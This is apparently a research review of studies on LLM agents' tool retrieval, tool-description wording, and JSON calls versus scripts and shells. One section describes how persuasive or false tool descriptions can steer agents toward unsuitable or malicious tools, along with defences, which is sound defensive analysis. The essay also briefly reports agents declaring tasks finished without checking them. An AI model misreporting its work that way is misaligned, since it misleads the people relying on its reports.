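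The agent rarely completed a task when the search missed a function it needed. Zhang gave an agent the trained search model's results on 60 tasks. It completed all 21 tasks for which the results contained every necessary function, but only 2 of the other 39. The agent completed 26 of those 39 when it received the right functions, so although they may have been harder, difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. The agent also used about twice as many prompt tokens with the search results as with the right functions, which wasted much of the context that retrieval was supposed to save. A real system could let the agent search again after starting a task, but this test didn't.

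Planning before searching may help with complicated requests. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) tested this on 46,984 API functions. The model first made up names for the tools it expected to need. The software used these names only to search for similar real tools, so inventing them did no harm. Zhang reports that this worked better than searching with the user's own words when a request needed several tools, but not when it needed one, and that it roughly doubled the cost.

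### Loading every description

The documentation for AppWorld's 456 functions takes up 64,874 tokens, which fits in a current model's context. An agent that loads all of it can't fail to retrieve a page it needs, but it must process those tokens in every call and choose from a longer list of functions.

Older and smaller models do worse with longer tool lists. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three such models chose the right tool about 10 percentage points less often when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy declines once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. Its agent software now searches for tools by default instead of loading them all.

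Newer models seem to handle long tool lists better. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways, which are programs that connect an agent to many tool servers. Some gateways gave the agent every tool description at the start, while others gave it a few functions for finding tools. When the researchers added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools, success declined only slightly with the full list and hardly changed with search.

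Which approach worked better depended on the model. With GPT-5.1, loading everything was better even when many of the tools were irrelevant. With GPT-5.4, search was better once there were enough irrelevant tools. Zhang reports that when GPT-5.4 was replaced with GPT-5.1, the search-based gateways lost 37.6 points on average and the others lost 11.9. Searching is an extra task that the agent can fail at, so a weaker model may do better with a list that is too long.

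This was a fairly easy test of long lists, because the researchers removed any added tool that overlapped with the task's subject. A company's own tools probably include many similar ones, such as functions for counting, listing and adding up refunds. These are harder to tell apart, whether the agent reads the whole list or searches it.

Agents can also fail after finding the right tools. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), agents had to identify suitable tools among 220. Of the failures that the benchmark's software diagnosed, 63.3% came from poor reasoning rather than from the tool calls. Some agents ran the right tools successfully, then stopped too early or drew the wrong conclusion from the results.

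### Do natural-language functions need less documentation?

One function description is much shorter than a guide to a language. But a guide is roughly the same length however many programs an agent writes, while function descriptions add up:

| Documentation | Tokens in total | Tokens per function |
|---|---|---|
| FORM syntax guide, as used in the tests | about 1,500–2,000 | – |
| AppWorld, 456 functions | 64,874 | 142 |
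| ToolRet, 43,215 tools | about 7.5 million | 175 |
| MCP-Bench, 257 tools from real servers | 59,278 | 231 |
| Five common tool servers, 58 tools | about 55,000 | about 950 |

The last row is an Anthropic example quoted by Arcade, a company that sells tool infrastructure. The 11 tools for the messaging service Slack alone take about 21,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the FORM guide. About ten function descriptions of ToolRet's average length would be as long as the guide.

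Natural-language functions therefore need less documentation when an agent has a handful of tools, but not when it has hundreds. Writing the descriptions in natural language has little effect on how much is needed. The description of `refund_count` is short because the function hides the tables, units and filters, and it would be about as short in a JSON schema as in prose.

Low-level programs need documentation for more than syntax, though. SQL needs no syntax guide, but the definitions that Rumiantsau and Fokeev added for 25 tables were about 1.5 times as long as the FORM guide. A company with hundreds of tables would need far more definitions, and an agent might have to search them too.

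Once both kinds of documentation are too large for the context, the comparison depends on *r*, the chance that a search finds a given page, and *k*, the number of pages the agent needs. High-level functions should lower *k*. To write the refund query in SQL, an agent needs the pages on refunds, orders and shops, and perhaps one on what counts as a refund. If a search finds each page independently 90% of the time, it finds all four for 66% of requests. An agent that calls `refund_count` needs only one page, so the search finds what it needs for 90% of requests.

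However, a large collection of similar functions can lower *r*, and small functions that depend on each other raise *k* again. AppWorld's functions have plain-language names and descriptions, but the median request still needs six of them. If the function for sending a message also handled the login, a search would not have to find a separate login page, which it could miss because the user never mentioned logging in.

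## How much depends on the wording of a tool's description?

Finding the right page helps only if it contains what the agent needs to know. A model has no access to the code inside a tool, so it must infer from the name, description and schema what the tool does, what its limits are and what each argument means. Wording matters for structured calls as well as for yes/no lists, because a schema can require `min_amount` to be a number, but only words can explain which amount it refers to.

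### A missing sentence

Suppose a shop gives back 120 euros of the price of a 300-euro coat because a seam is torn. `refund_count` includes partial refunds like this one, but its description doesn't mention them:

```
Counts refunds above a minimum amount in one city between two dates.
```

A fuller description would be:

```
Counts refunds above a minimum amount in one city between two dates.
Includes partial refunds, such as money back for a damaged item.
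To count full refunds only, use full_refund_count.
```

If the manager asks how many full refunds over 100 euros the Berlin shops issued last week, an agent with the first description will probably call `refund_count` and report 14. An agent with the second description has good reason to call the other function, which might return 9. Reporting 14 would be a semantic error, so the agent would get no error message.

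Wrong or incomplete descriptions are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and found wrong explanations of arguments on 3,449 of them and missing descriptions of the returned value on 3,093. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) cites an older study of nine software libraries with 5,334 parameters that had to follow some rule. For 86% of those parameters, the rule appeared only in the code.

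A description can also contradict its own schema. In one function-calling benchmark, the description of a music search gives "dontcare" as the year to enter for songs from any year, but the schema accepts only a whole number. The model could leave the year out, but the description doesn't mention that option. Huang found this kind of contradiction in 50 of the 121 test questions that two GPT-5.6 models both failed.

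### Changing only the text

In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters by rewriting only the descriptions and keeping the schemas fixed. In one example, a tool finds the year a scientific work was published. Asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, an agent entered the name of the law as the title. When the description called for the work's full title, the agent entered the title of Newton's book and the call worked.

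The researchers compared the original descriptions with two rewritten sets. A language model wrote the first set by following general guidelines, such as explaining when to use the tool and which values each argument accepts. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 991 tools to write the second. Its early training examples included records of agents succeeding and failing with a tool. Later examples increasingly left these records out, so the model learned to work from the original description and schema alone. The table shows the share of requests GPT-4.1 completed with tools that the small model had never seen.

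| Requests | Original text | General guidelines | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various services, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| Various services, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| Film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

Rewriting tool descriptions made little difference to one-step requests but added 8 to 25 points elsewhere, probably because errors compound over several steps. Except on the film database, most of the gain came from the general guidelines. A builder can apply these without training a model.

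The benefit was larger when the agent had more tools to choose from. With up to 150 extra tools, most of them unrelated to the request, the trained rewriter's descriptions raised the success rate by an average of 61% relative to the originals. On a standard function-calling benchmark, however, they added at most about 2.4 points for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, probably in part because much of that benchmark's documentation is already adequate. On part of a later version of the benchmark, Huang found that the stronger GPT-5.6 answered 62% of the questions from the unmodified text.

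### Facts that a rewriter can't infer

The trained rewriter often adds limits that its input doesn't state. For a service that rates how walkable a place is, it inferred from the schema that one option accepts only the text `1`, not `true`. Guo and colleagues present this as a success, but they didn't measure how often the model invents a limit, and they warn that it may do so for unfamiliar tools. No rewriter could tell from the schema of `refund_count` whether partial refunds count. It would have to leave the question open or guess, and a wrong guess would mislead every agent that read it.

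Huang's benchmark tests this kind of hidden rule with 20 tools and 344 tasks. Each tool has one description with a planted defect and another, written by hand, that states the rule. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and the less capable Luna, used the tools. With the defective descriptions, 60% of Luna's sessions and 46% of Sol's ended in a wrong answer. About half of these wrong answers came without a rejected call, a refusal or a retry. Real tools should cause fewer errors, because Huang chose rules that a competent engineer wouldn't guess.

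The benchmark's efficiency score is the number of calls an agent made divided by the smallest number that would have sufficed. A wrong answer counts as 25 calls. Luna scored between 13 and 14 with the defective descriptions and about 1.2 with the good ones. Huang acknowledges that the penalty for wrong answers makes up at least 93% of every total, so the score mostly measures correctness. The difference in efficiency alone was much smaller. On the 60 tasks that Luna could solve with every set of repaired descriptions, it needed 1.43 calls per correct answer with the defective descriptions and 1.02 with the good ones.

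One sentence can matter this much even in documentation that nobody has tampered with. In an existing benchmark for shop assistants, the description of an order-lookup tool warns that order numbers start with a # symbol. When Huang deleted the warning and its example, the score worsened from 1, the best possible, to 17.4.

Huang also had language models repair the defective descriptions, giving the models different amounts of evidence. In the table, 100% would mean that Luna made no more calls than necessary.

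| What the rewriter could see | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The existing description and schema | 1% |
| Results of its own test calls | 10% |
| Records of agents' work, one at a time | 13% |
| All the training records at once | 33% |
| All the training records, marked right or wrong | 58% |

The schema-only result is compatible with the gains that Guo and colleagues found. Many of their tools had vague descriptions and fairly ordinary limits, which a model can infer from names and types. Huang's tools had unusual rules, and a rewriter needs evidence to discover those. The advantage of reading all the records at once also seems to come mostly from having more evidence. When that method read only 20 records, it closed 14% of the gap, compared with 11% for a method that read 23 one at a time. The descriptions written by hand closed about 98%, so it is probably best to ask whoever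 wrote the function, if they are available.

Repairing one tool's description can also lead agents to call a different tool by mistake. One rewriter added an accurate note that a document search works only for regions the user is entitled to see. Agents given the new description sometimes called a tool for checking the user's permissions instead. This happened in 27 of about 1,600 calls with rewritten descriptions, and never in 2,064 sessions with the defective or handwritten ones. All 27 cases involved these two tools, the most similar pair in the benchmark. A company's own tools may well include many such pairs, so testing a new description alongside the others is safer.

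### Shorter text or more information?

Documentation can include much more than a sentence about a tool's purpose. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected documentation for 24,955 tools from 14 datasets and identified 17 kinds of information in it. All 14 datasets gave the tool's name and function, but only four included examples of use, two advised on when to use a tool, and two stated the conditions for calling it.

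The researchers then tested each kind of information on a benchmark of office tasks, removing it from documentation that included it and adding it to documentation that didn't. A single change moved the success rate by 6.3 percentage points on average. Adding the conditions for calling a tool raised GPT-4o's success rate in all three areas of work they report, by 0.75 to 11.25 points. Removing the labels that mark arguments as optional lowered the success rates of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 7.5 points.

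Lu and colleagues conclude that no fixed style of documentation suits every agent, partly because the effect of 12 of the 17 kinds of information changed direction between models. That count is weak evidence, because the models would disagree on about 13 of the 17 by chance if each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative for each of the three models. Some of the larger effects are probably real, but such comparisons can be noisy. In Huang's repeated tests, when Luna used exactly the same text twice, the ratio between the two costs fell between 0.64 and 1.56 in 95% of comparisons.

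The better evidence for adapting documentation comes from DocsChisel, an optimiser that the same researchers built. It compares an agent's failed attempts with the correct answers, then adds, removes or rewrites information about one tool at a time. It keeps the version that works best on a separate set of tasks. On 829 new requests, it raised the average success rate by 96% in relative terms. The gain would look smaller in percentage points, because success was very low in some areas to begin with.

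Even with the best optimised descriptions, a GPT-4o agent completed only 56% of data analysis tasks, although it chose exactly the right tools 94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had optimised those descriptions. With descriptions optimised by GPT-4o, the same agent completed only 21% of the tasks.

DocsChisel's descriptions averaged 189 tokens, compared with 153 for the originals. An earlier method, EasyTool, takes the opposite approach and condenses each description into a fixed template, which cut the average to 83 tokens. Its results vary:

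- With GPT-4.1, Guo and colleagues found that EasyTool raised success from 49.5% to 52.5% on the film database and from 34.9% to 43.2% on Spotify.
- On the collection of various services, it did worse than the original text. Guo and colleagues suggest that its prompts suited older models.
- In Huang's benchmark, EasyTool was the method that saw only the schema and closed 1% of the gap.

Shortening a tool's description can remove repetition, but it can't add a missing rule, and a fixed template may cut something the agent needs. Longer descriptions aren't necessarily better either. DRAFT, another rewriting method, produced descriptions as long as DocsChisel's, but agents did much worse with them.

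Length becomes a problem when an agent has many tools. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analyses 399 pieces of feedback about the Model Context Protocol and reports that some tools failed to work because their descriptions were too long. Users also complained of prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were instructions for such tools. For `refund_count`, the sentence about partial refunds is worth the dozen or so tokens it adds, but a general account of what refunds are would not be.

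### The same tool in different words

The wording of a tool's description can affect whether an agent uses the tool, even when what the tool does stays the same. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45% to 92% of attempts at one type of task, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. Llama 3.1 8B varied much less, from 79% to 87%. Rewording the prompts also reduced the advantage of Natural Language Tools.

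When several tools can do the same job, the wording of their descriptions can decide which one the agent picks. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited tool descriptions without changing the tools. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with the most effective edits more than ten times as often as the same tools with their original descriptions. The size of the effect varied by model.

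In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with real services. They gave seven models 1,000 requests, each with five services that could handle it, and rotated the list so that every service came first equally often. An even split would have required moving between 25% and 37% of each model's choices to a different service. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted 34% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices. Changing the names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

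The best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's description matched the meaning of the request. This is a sensible basis for choosing, but even combined with six other features, it explained less than 40% of the variation. Blankenstein and colleagues found no consistent effect from promotional language.

A later experiment, Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026), did find one. Wang showed GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini two tools at a time and made them call one. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, with no information about what the tool could do, made the models choose that tool about 43 points more often. For nano, the praise had a larger effect than a checkable specification. The two studies probably disagree because Blankenstein and colleagues looked for patterns among 50 existing descriptions that differed in many ways, while Wang changed one thing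 at a time.

Praise does little harm if both tools can do the job, but Wang also tested praise for tools that couldn't. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language. Both models did worse with numerical limits. When a tool's limit was too small for the task, nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, which involved a 300 MB file and two tools with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, nano chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it.

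Wang also gave five models a plain description and a sales-heavy one for the same tool, in a less controlled comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy version 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 95%. List order also had a large effect. With two neutral descriptions, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 chose the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude chose it in 21%. The GPT-5.4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more recent than the models in the 2025 studies, but the main experiment used only the two small GPT-5.4 models and forced them to pick a tool. A stronger model that can ask a question or test both tools may well do better.

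### Who writes the description?

This sensitivity is also a security weakness, because anyone who writes a tool's description can influence what an agent does. An agent that takes tools from a public directory reads descriptions by people its developer doesn't know, who may exaggerate what a tool does, conceal its limits or try to direct the agent's behaviour in other ways. A schema check examines only the form of a call, so it cannot detect a false description.

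Several studies have measured possible defences:

| Defence | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Listing limits in separate fields | Nano chose the capable tool 26 points more often; mini did not improve |
| Also removing the sales text | Both models chose the capable tool another 13 points more often |
| Labelling a tool "Sponsored" | Four of five models chose it 26 to 34 points less often; DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed |
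| Warning the model that some tools are commercial partners | Only Claude changed noticeably, by 12 points |
| Filtering for suitable tools, then choosing at random | Choices among equivalent tools became much more even |

The first four results come from Wang, who concludes that directories should present limits in separate fields, hide sales text from agents and vary the order of the list. The fields help only if someone verifies their contents, because a provider can put a false limit in a field as easily as in a sentence.

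Blankenstein and colleagues tested a defence in which a small model first selected the services that could handle the request, and software then chose one of them at random. Over 99% of the services the model selected were suitable, and it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice removes the advantage of persuasive wording among the selected services. But the model still relies on descriptions to select them, so a service could get through by making a false claim about what it does. Random choice also gives slow services as many calls as fast ones.

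These tests mostly concern ordinary sales language, and deliberate manipulation may be harder to stop. Wang cites earlier research in which descriptions designed to promote malicious tools still worked despite defences in the prompt. Developers therefore have good reason to vet tools before an agent can see them, including by checking each description against what the tool does.

Vetting a tool's description protects an agent only as long as the description stays the same. A developer can store the approved text and require a new review before the agent sees any change. But an approved description becomes inaccurate if the function changes and the text doesn't, so the review has to cover both.

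Limited permissions restrict what a tool can do even when the agent relies on a false description. If the account that `refund_count` uses can only read the refunds table, the tool can't issue a refund, regardless of its description. It could still return a wrong count.

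## Do agents do better writing code than making calls?

In most experiments that compare the two, agents that write whole programs do about as well as agents that make short JSON calls, and in some they do much better. This suggests that strict syntax is not the main cause of agents' mistakes, because if it were, the agents writing programs should do worse.

Python may suit a language model even though it has far more rules than JSON. Training data contains far more Python than tool calls. A script can also store a result in a variable, repeat a call in a loop, and choose the next step with an if-statement. It can make several calls without the agent having to run the model again after each one. The results stay in the script's memory, and only what the script prints enters the model's context.

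Suppose the manager wants the agent to find the Berlin shop with the most refunds over 100 euros last week and email the number to whoever runs that shop. With structured calls, the agent needs three:

```json
{"name": "list_refunds",
 "arguments": {"city": "Berlin", "min_amount": 100,
               "start": "2026-11-23", "end": "2026-11-29"}}

{"name": "shop_manager",
 "arguments": {"shop": "Alexanderplatz"}}

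{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "alexanderplatz@example.com",
               "text": "Your shop issued 6 refunds over 100 euros."}}
```

The model has to wait for each result before it can write the next call. After the first one, it also has to read all 14 refunds and count them by shop. A script can do the whole job in one step:

```python
from collections import Counter

refunds = list_refunds(city="Berlin", min_amount=100,
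                       start="2026-11-23", end="2026-11-29")
shop, number = Counter(r["shop"] for r in refunds).most_common(1)[0]
address = shop_manager(shop=shop)
send_email(to=address,
           text=f"Your shop issued {number} refunds over 100 euros.")
```

Python does the counting here, and the 14 records never reach the model. But the model has to write the whole plan before it sees any data. If two shops tie for first place, this script emails only one of them, whereas a model reading the list might notice the tie.

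The saving grows with the amount of data. Anthropic's *编程式工具调用*, the Chinese edition of its guide to programmatic tool calling, gives the example of checking 20 employees' spending against their budgets. With separate calls, the model runs 20 times and reads thousands of expense items. A script can make all 20 lookups and return only the employees who overspent. Anthropic also reports that scripts improved results on two web-research benchmarks by an average of 11% while using 24% fewer input tokens.

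### CodeAct

The claim that agents do better when they act by writing code goes back to CodeAct, a method in which every action is Python code. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models, comparing CodeAct with actions written as JSON or as text in a fixed format.

The first test required only one call per task, so loops and variables couldn't help. Code was the best format for 8 of the 17 models. Open models did badly with JSON, but closed models did reasonably well, perhaps because their developers had trained them to write it.

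The second test had 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code was best, or tied for best, with 12 models. The strongest model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns with code. Some of the gap in success rates may come from the limit of ten turns per task. GPT-4 averaged 7.6 turns with JSON, so some of its runs probably hit the limit before finishing. Most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format.

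### The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. For the script condition, they turned each function's schema into a Python function that the model could import and call. A request counted as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments.

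They also ran three smaller tests: chains in which each call depends on the one before, large numbers of independent calls, and long lists of irrelevant functions. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Test | Tasks | JSON calls | Scripts | Models at least as accurate with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 11 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 7 |
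| 7 to 48 independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 13 |
| Only the relevant functions | 31 | 83.6% | 72.6% | 4 |
| 128 functions, mostly irrelevant | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 6 |

The paper emphasises that scripts did at least as well as JSON with 11 of the 14 models on the main benchmark. JSON still has a slightly higher average, because the other three models scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts. Without those three, scripts average 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

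GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini all failed in the same way. In scripts longer than one line, they wrote each line break as the two characters `\n`, which Python rejected. This is an interface error, so it is not evidence of whether the calls were right or wrong. Software could probably repair many such scripts before running them.

Patel and colleagues interpret the fault as a limit of older models. But GPT-5.4 mini has the fault and is seven months newer than GPT-5 nano, which wrote proper line breaks from the same prompt. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini scored over 80% with scripts on the chains and 100% on the independent calls, so the fault didn't stop them from writing scripts in general.

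Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, gained the most from scripts, at 10.6 points each. Sol rose from 72% with JSON to 83% with scripts, and Terra from 74% to 84%. GPT-4o scored 82% with JSON, so much of their gain may reflect an unusual weakness with JSON on this benchmark.

On chains, scripts helped some of the strongest models considerably. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 80.8% to 94.2%. Patel and colleagues report an 18.8-point advantage for scripts on chains of at least 12 calls, though at most 17 of the 52 tasks were that long. Scripts have the lower overall average because of GPT-4.1's line breaks. Without that model, scripts lead 88.8% to 87.1%. Patel and colleagues write that every Claude model did at least as well with scripts in all three smaller tests, but their results show Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 88.5% to 73.1% on chains.

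Thirteen of the 14 models also finished the chains faster with scripts than with JSON, typically in about half the time. The exception, GPT-5, took 2.8 times as long with scripts because it reasoned at length before writing them.

The chain test doesn't cover passing real results from one function to the next, which should be the main advantage of a script. The benchmark's functions only return the arguments they receive. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7 and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference function, ignored the result, calculated 2π × 7 itself and passed 43.98 to the next function. An agent couldn't find out how many refunds Berlin issued without using the data a function returns. The test therefore measures whether models write correct arguments in a script, but not whether scripts handle real data well.

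On tasks with many independent calls, ten models scored 100% with both JSON calls and scripts. GPT-5 improved the most with scripts, from 71.9% to 96.9%, because it left out JSON calls when a task needed more than 13. Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 JSON calls in one reply without missing any, but on tasks that needed 100 it never made them all, while its scripts did. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with JSON, so this is a weakness of particular models. Scripts used fewer tokens than JSON once a task needed about 26 calls or more, because a loop is the same length for 100 shops as for three.

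The last comparison tests whether irrelevant functions confuse the models. When the list grew to 128 functions, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with JSON and rose by 5.5 with scripts, which Patel and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. But JSON was still more accurate with the long list, by about 81% to 78%. It is also odd that irrelevant functions would improve accuracy. The three models with the line-break fault improved by 13 to 35 points and account for nearly all of the rise. The other 11 improved by an average of 0.6 points, which is small given that each of the 31 tasks is worth more than three points.

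### What a flat list of calls can't express

A list of JSON calls has no way to show that one action should continue until another has finished. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShell*, ran into this problem with a small four-legged robot that can walk, talk and move its head and ears. They designed a notation based on XML in which one action can contain another. An instruction to keep turning until the robot has shaken its ears three times might look like this:

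```xml
<rotate>
  <shake_ears times="3"/>
</rotate>
```

The robot starts turning at the first tag and stops at the last one, after the ears have finished. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 test tasks with this notation but only 6 with ordinary function calls. The function calls failed in three ways:

- The model dropped actions from longer sequences, such as the last step of "forward, turn, forward".
- The service kept speech and function calls in separate parts of the reply, so the robot couldn't greet someone while walking.
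- A flat list couldn't tie the end of one action to the end of another.

The test used only one model and 15 tasks, which the researchers designed to cover these patterns. A developer could also fix some of the failures without a new notation. A function for speaking would put speech in the same list as movement, and `rotate` could take an argument for when to stop. But each pattern fixed this way needs another function or argument, while a nested notation or a programming language can express it with existing functions. The successful notation was also strict, with tags that have to match.

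### Is it the code, or what the code can reach?

An agent that writes code can often do things that an agent with a list of functions can't, so a comparison between them may measure coverage instead of format. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, provide the best evidence for separating the two. Their study, published in September 2026, compares five interfaces:

- named tools with schemas, which the agent calls one at a time
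- a shell, where the agent can run any command in bash, a common language for operating a computer
- the shell and the named tools together
- the shell and a folder in which the agent can save programs for later tasks
- scripts that can call the named tools but have no access to a shell

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 used each interface on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with 174 tasks such as comparing résumés with hiring requirements. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Most of these tasks involve analysing or editing documents. The scores reflect how much of each task the agent completed.

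| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Scripts that call named tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and named tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and saved programs | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

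The agent has the same tools in the first two rows, so comparing them shows the effect of format. Averaged over the two models, scripts scored 3.5 points higher than named tools on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents, though the second difference could easily be chance. The shell, which also lets the agent go beyond the listed tools, scored 24.6 points higher than named tools on TheAgentCompany and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from this wider access rather than from writing code.

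In terms of the coverage calculation for high-level functions, the shell raises the share of requests that an agent can handle at all. How much it helps depends on how good the list of tools is. TheAgentCompany doesn't come with one, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools, which didn't cover everything a shell command could reach. A better list might well narrow the gap. The agents with only named tools often left work incomplete or couldn't access something they needed, which also suggests poor coverage.

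The shell was also the cheapest option. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 cost an average of $0.37 per task with the shell, $0.64 with scripts and $1.20 with named tools.

On TheAgentCompany, 65% of executions succeeded for scripts that called the named tools, compared with 93% of single tool calls. A script typically contained two tool calls, which would have lowered the success rate only to about 87% if each call had independently succeeded 93% of the time. Mak and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty coordinating calls and handling errors inside a program it has already written.

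Saving programs for later in effect let the agents write their own high-level functions. Opus 4.8 wrote 21 of them on TheAgentCompany and reused 12 in later tasks, but scores didn't improve. The saved programs shortened later commands but probably added little knowledge that the agent couldn't have put into a new script.

A language model also sorted the failed attempts by type. The types differed more between the two benchmarks than between interfaces, and few had anything to do with whether the agent wrote JSON or code. On APEX-Agents, agents mostly missed requirements, misapplied professional rules, or gave wrong numbers or formats, whichever of the five interfaces they used. On TheAgentCompany, agents with a shell most often declared a task finished without checking it.

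Results differ much less when the interfaces give an agent the same abilities. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three interfaces: their full set of tools, a shell with a few tools for reading files, and a single tool that runs Python and shell commands. All three let the agent run arbitrary commands. On 100 real software repairs and a set of computation tasks, success rates differed by at most three percentage points between interfaces.

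Costs varied more. Compared with the cheapest alternative, the single code tool reduced Claude Code's costs by 25% on computation and Codex's by 20% on repairs. It raised Claude Code's costs on repairs by 14%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The extra cost came mostly from repairs that failed or succeeded only some of the time. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping Claude Code's editing tools for that kind of work.

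A single program works less well when the agent needs to react to what it finds. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared separate calls with single programs on ten tool servers. The programs used fewer tokens and far fewer turns, and quality was similar on most tasks. The programs did worse on some tasks involving three servers because they lacked a branch for a case the model hadn't foreseen. Separate calls also sometimes did better at summarising text from sources such as Wikipedia, where each result affects what to look for next. An agent can combine the two approaches by writing several short scripts and reading the output of each.

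### Expert libraries instead of wrappers

Code can also save builders the work of writing tools. Zhang and Yakobson (2026) make this case for computational materials science in *MatClaw*. An agent that relies on hand-written wrappers needs more of them for every new piece of scientific software. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent with 18 tools designed by experts. Their own agent, MatClaw, writes Python that calls existing scientific libraries, which already check inputs, convert file formats and recover from common errors.

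MatClaw's scripts are much higher-level than simulation input files because they use libraries that write those files and submit the jobs. The libraries in effect provide high-level functions, though scientists wrote them for other scientists rather than for an agent.

The agent still has to know how to call them. Zhang and Yakobson tested this with multiple-choice questions, which Gemini 3.0 Flash answered with and without searching the libraries' code or documentation:

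| Subject | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| pymatgen, a popular library | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| VASP, a specialised simulation program | 85.8% | 99.4% |
| jobflow-remote, a little-known library | 76.3% | 97.3% |

Without a search, accuracy fell as the software became more obscure, but searching nearly eliminated this drop. Error rates in real use are probably higher, because writing a correct call is harder than choosing one of four answers.

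In three demonstrations, the agent mostly wrote working code and fixed its own runtime errors. Its serious mistakes concerned the science. In one demonstration, it had to train a model of the forces in a crystal whose copper atoms can jump between two positions. It ran simulations lasting one picosecond, but a jump needs about ten picoseconds, so the training data contained no jumps. The model passed its accuracy test because the test data contained no jumps either. A second attempt succeeded after the researchers gave the agent a relevant paper and required at least 20 picoseconds per simulation.

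In another demonstration, adding one instruction to check that the simulation had settled reduced the uncertainty in a temperature estimate from 35 kelvin to 10. Zhang and Yakobson didn't build a version of MatClaw with hand-written tools, so the study doesn't show which approach is more accurate. It does show that an agent can write code well and still choose wrong values and strategies. A wrapper with a sensible minimum duration would have prevented the first mistake.

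Together with the larger comparisons, this suggests that a model's familiarity with a language and the feedback it gets matter more than how strict the syntax is. Models write Python and bash well enough that scripts usually match JSON calls and a shell can beat a list of named tools. They did far worse in the LAMMPS study, which used a rare language and gave them no documentation or error messages.

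These results are weaker evidence against high-level functions, because Patel and colleagues' scripts called the same named functions as the JSON did, and MatClaw relies on libraries that do the detailed work. None of these studies compared code with a plain-language yes/no list. CodeAct's text format came closest, but it was a fixed notation for calls with arguments.

### The price of running code

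An agent that can run any command is harder to restrict than one with a fixed list of functions. `refund_count` can only count refunds, while a shell command can do anything the agent's account permits, including deleting files or sending customer data to another computer.

Builders therefore run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and limited access to everything else. According to Anthropic, when Claude runs code in its chat application, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container whose files last only for the session. This protects the user's computer, but the code can't work with files stored there.

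Programmatic tool calling can be more restrictive. Mak and colleagues' version had no shell and could affect the outside world only through the listed tools. In Anthropic's version, the developer has to mark each tool that scripts may call. A developer could let scripts call `list_refunds` but leave `send_email` as a separate call that a person approves. If scripts could call `send_email`, a mistake in a loop could send hundreds of emails before anyone noticed.

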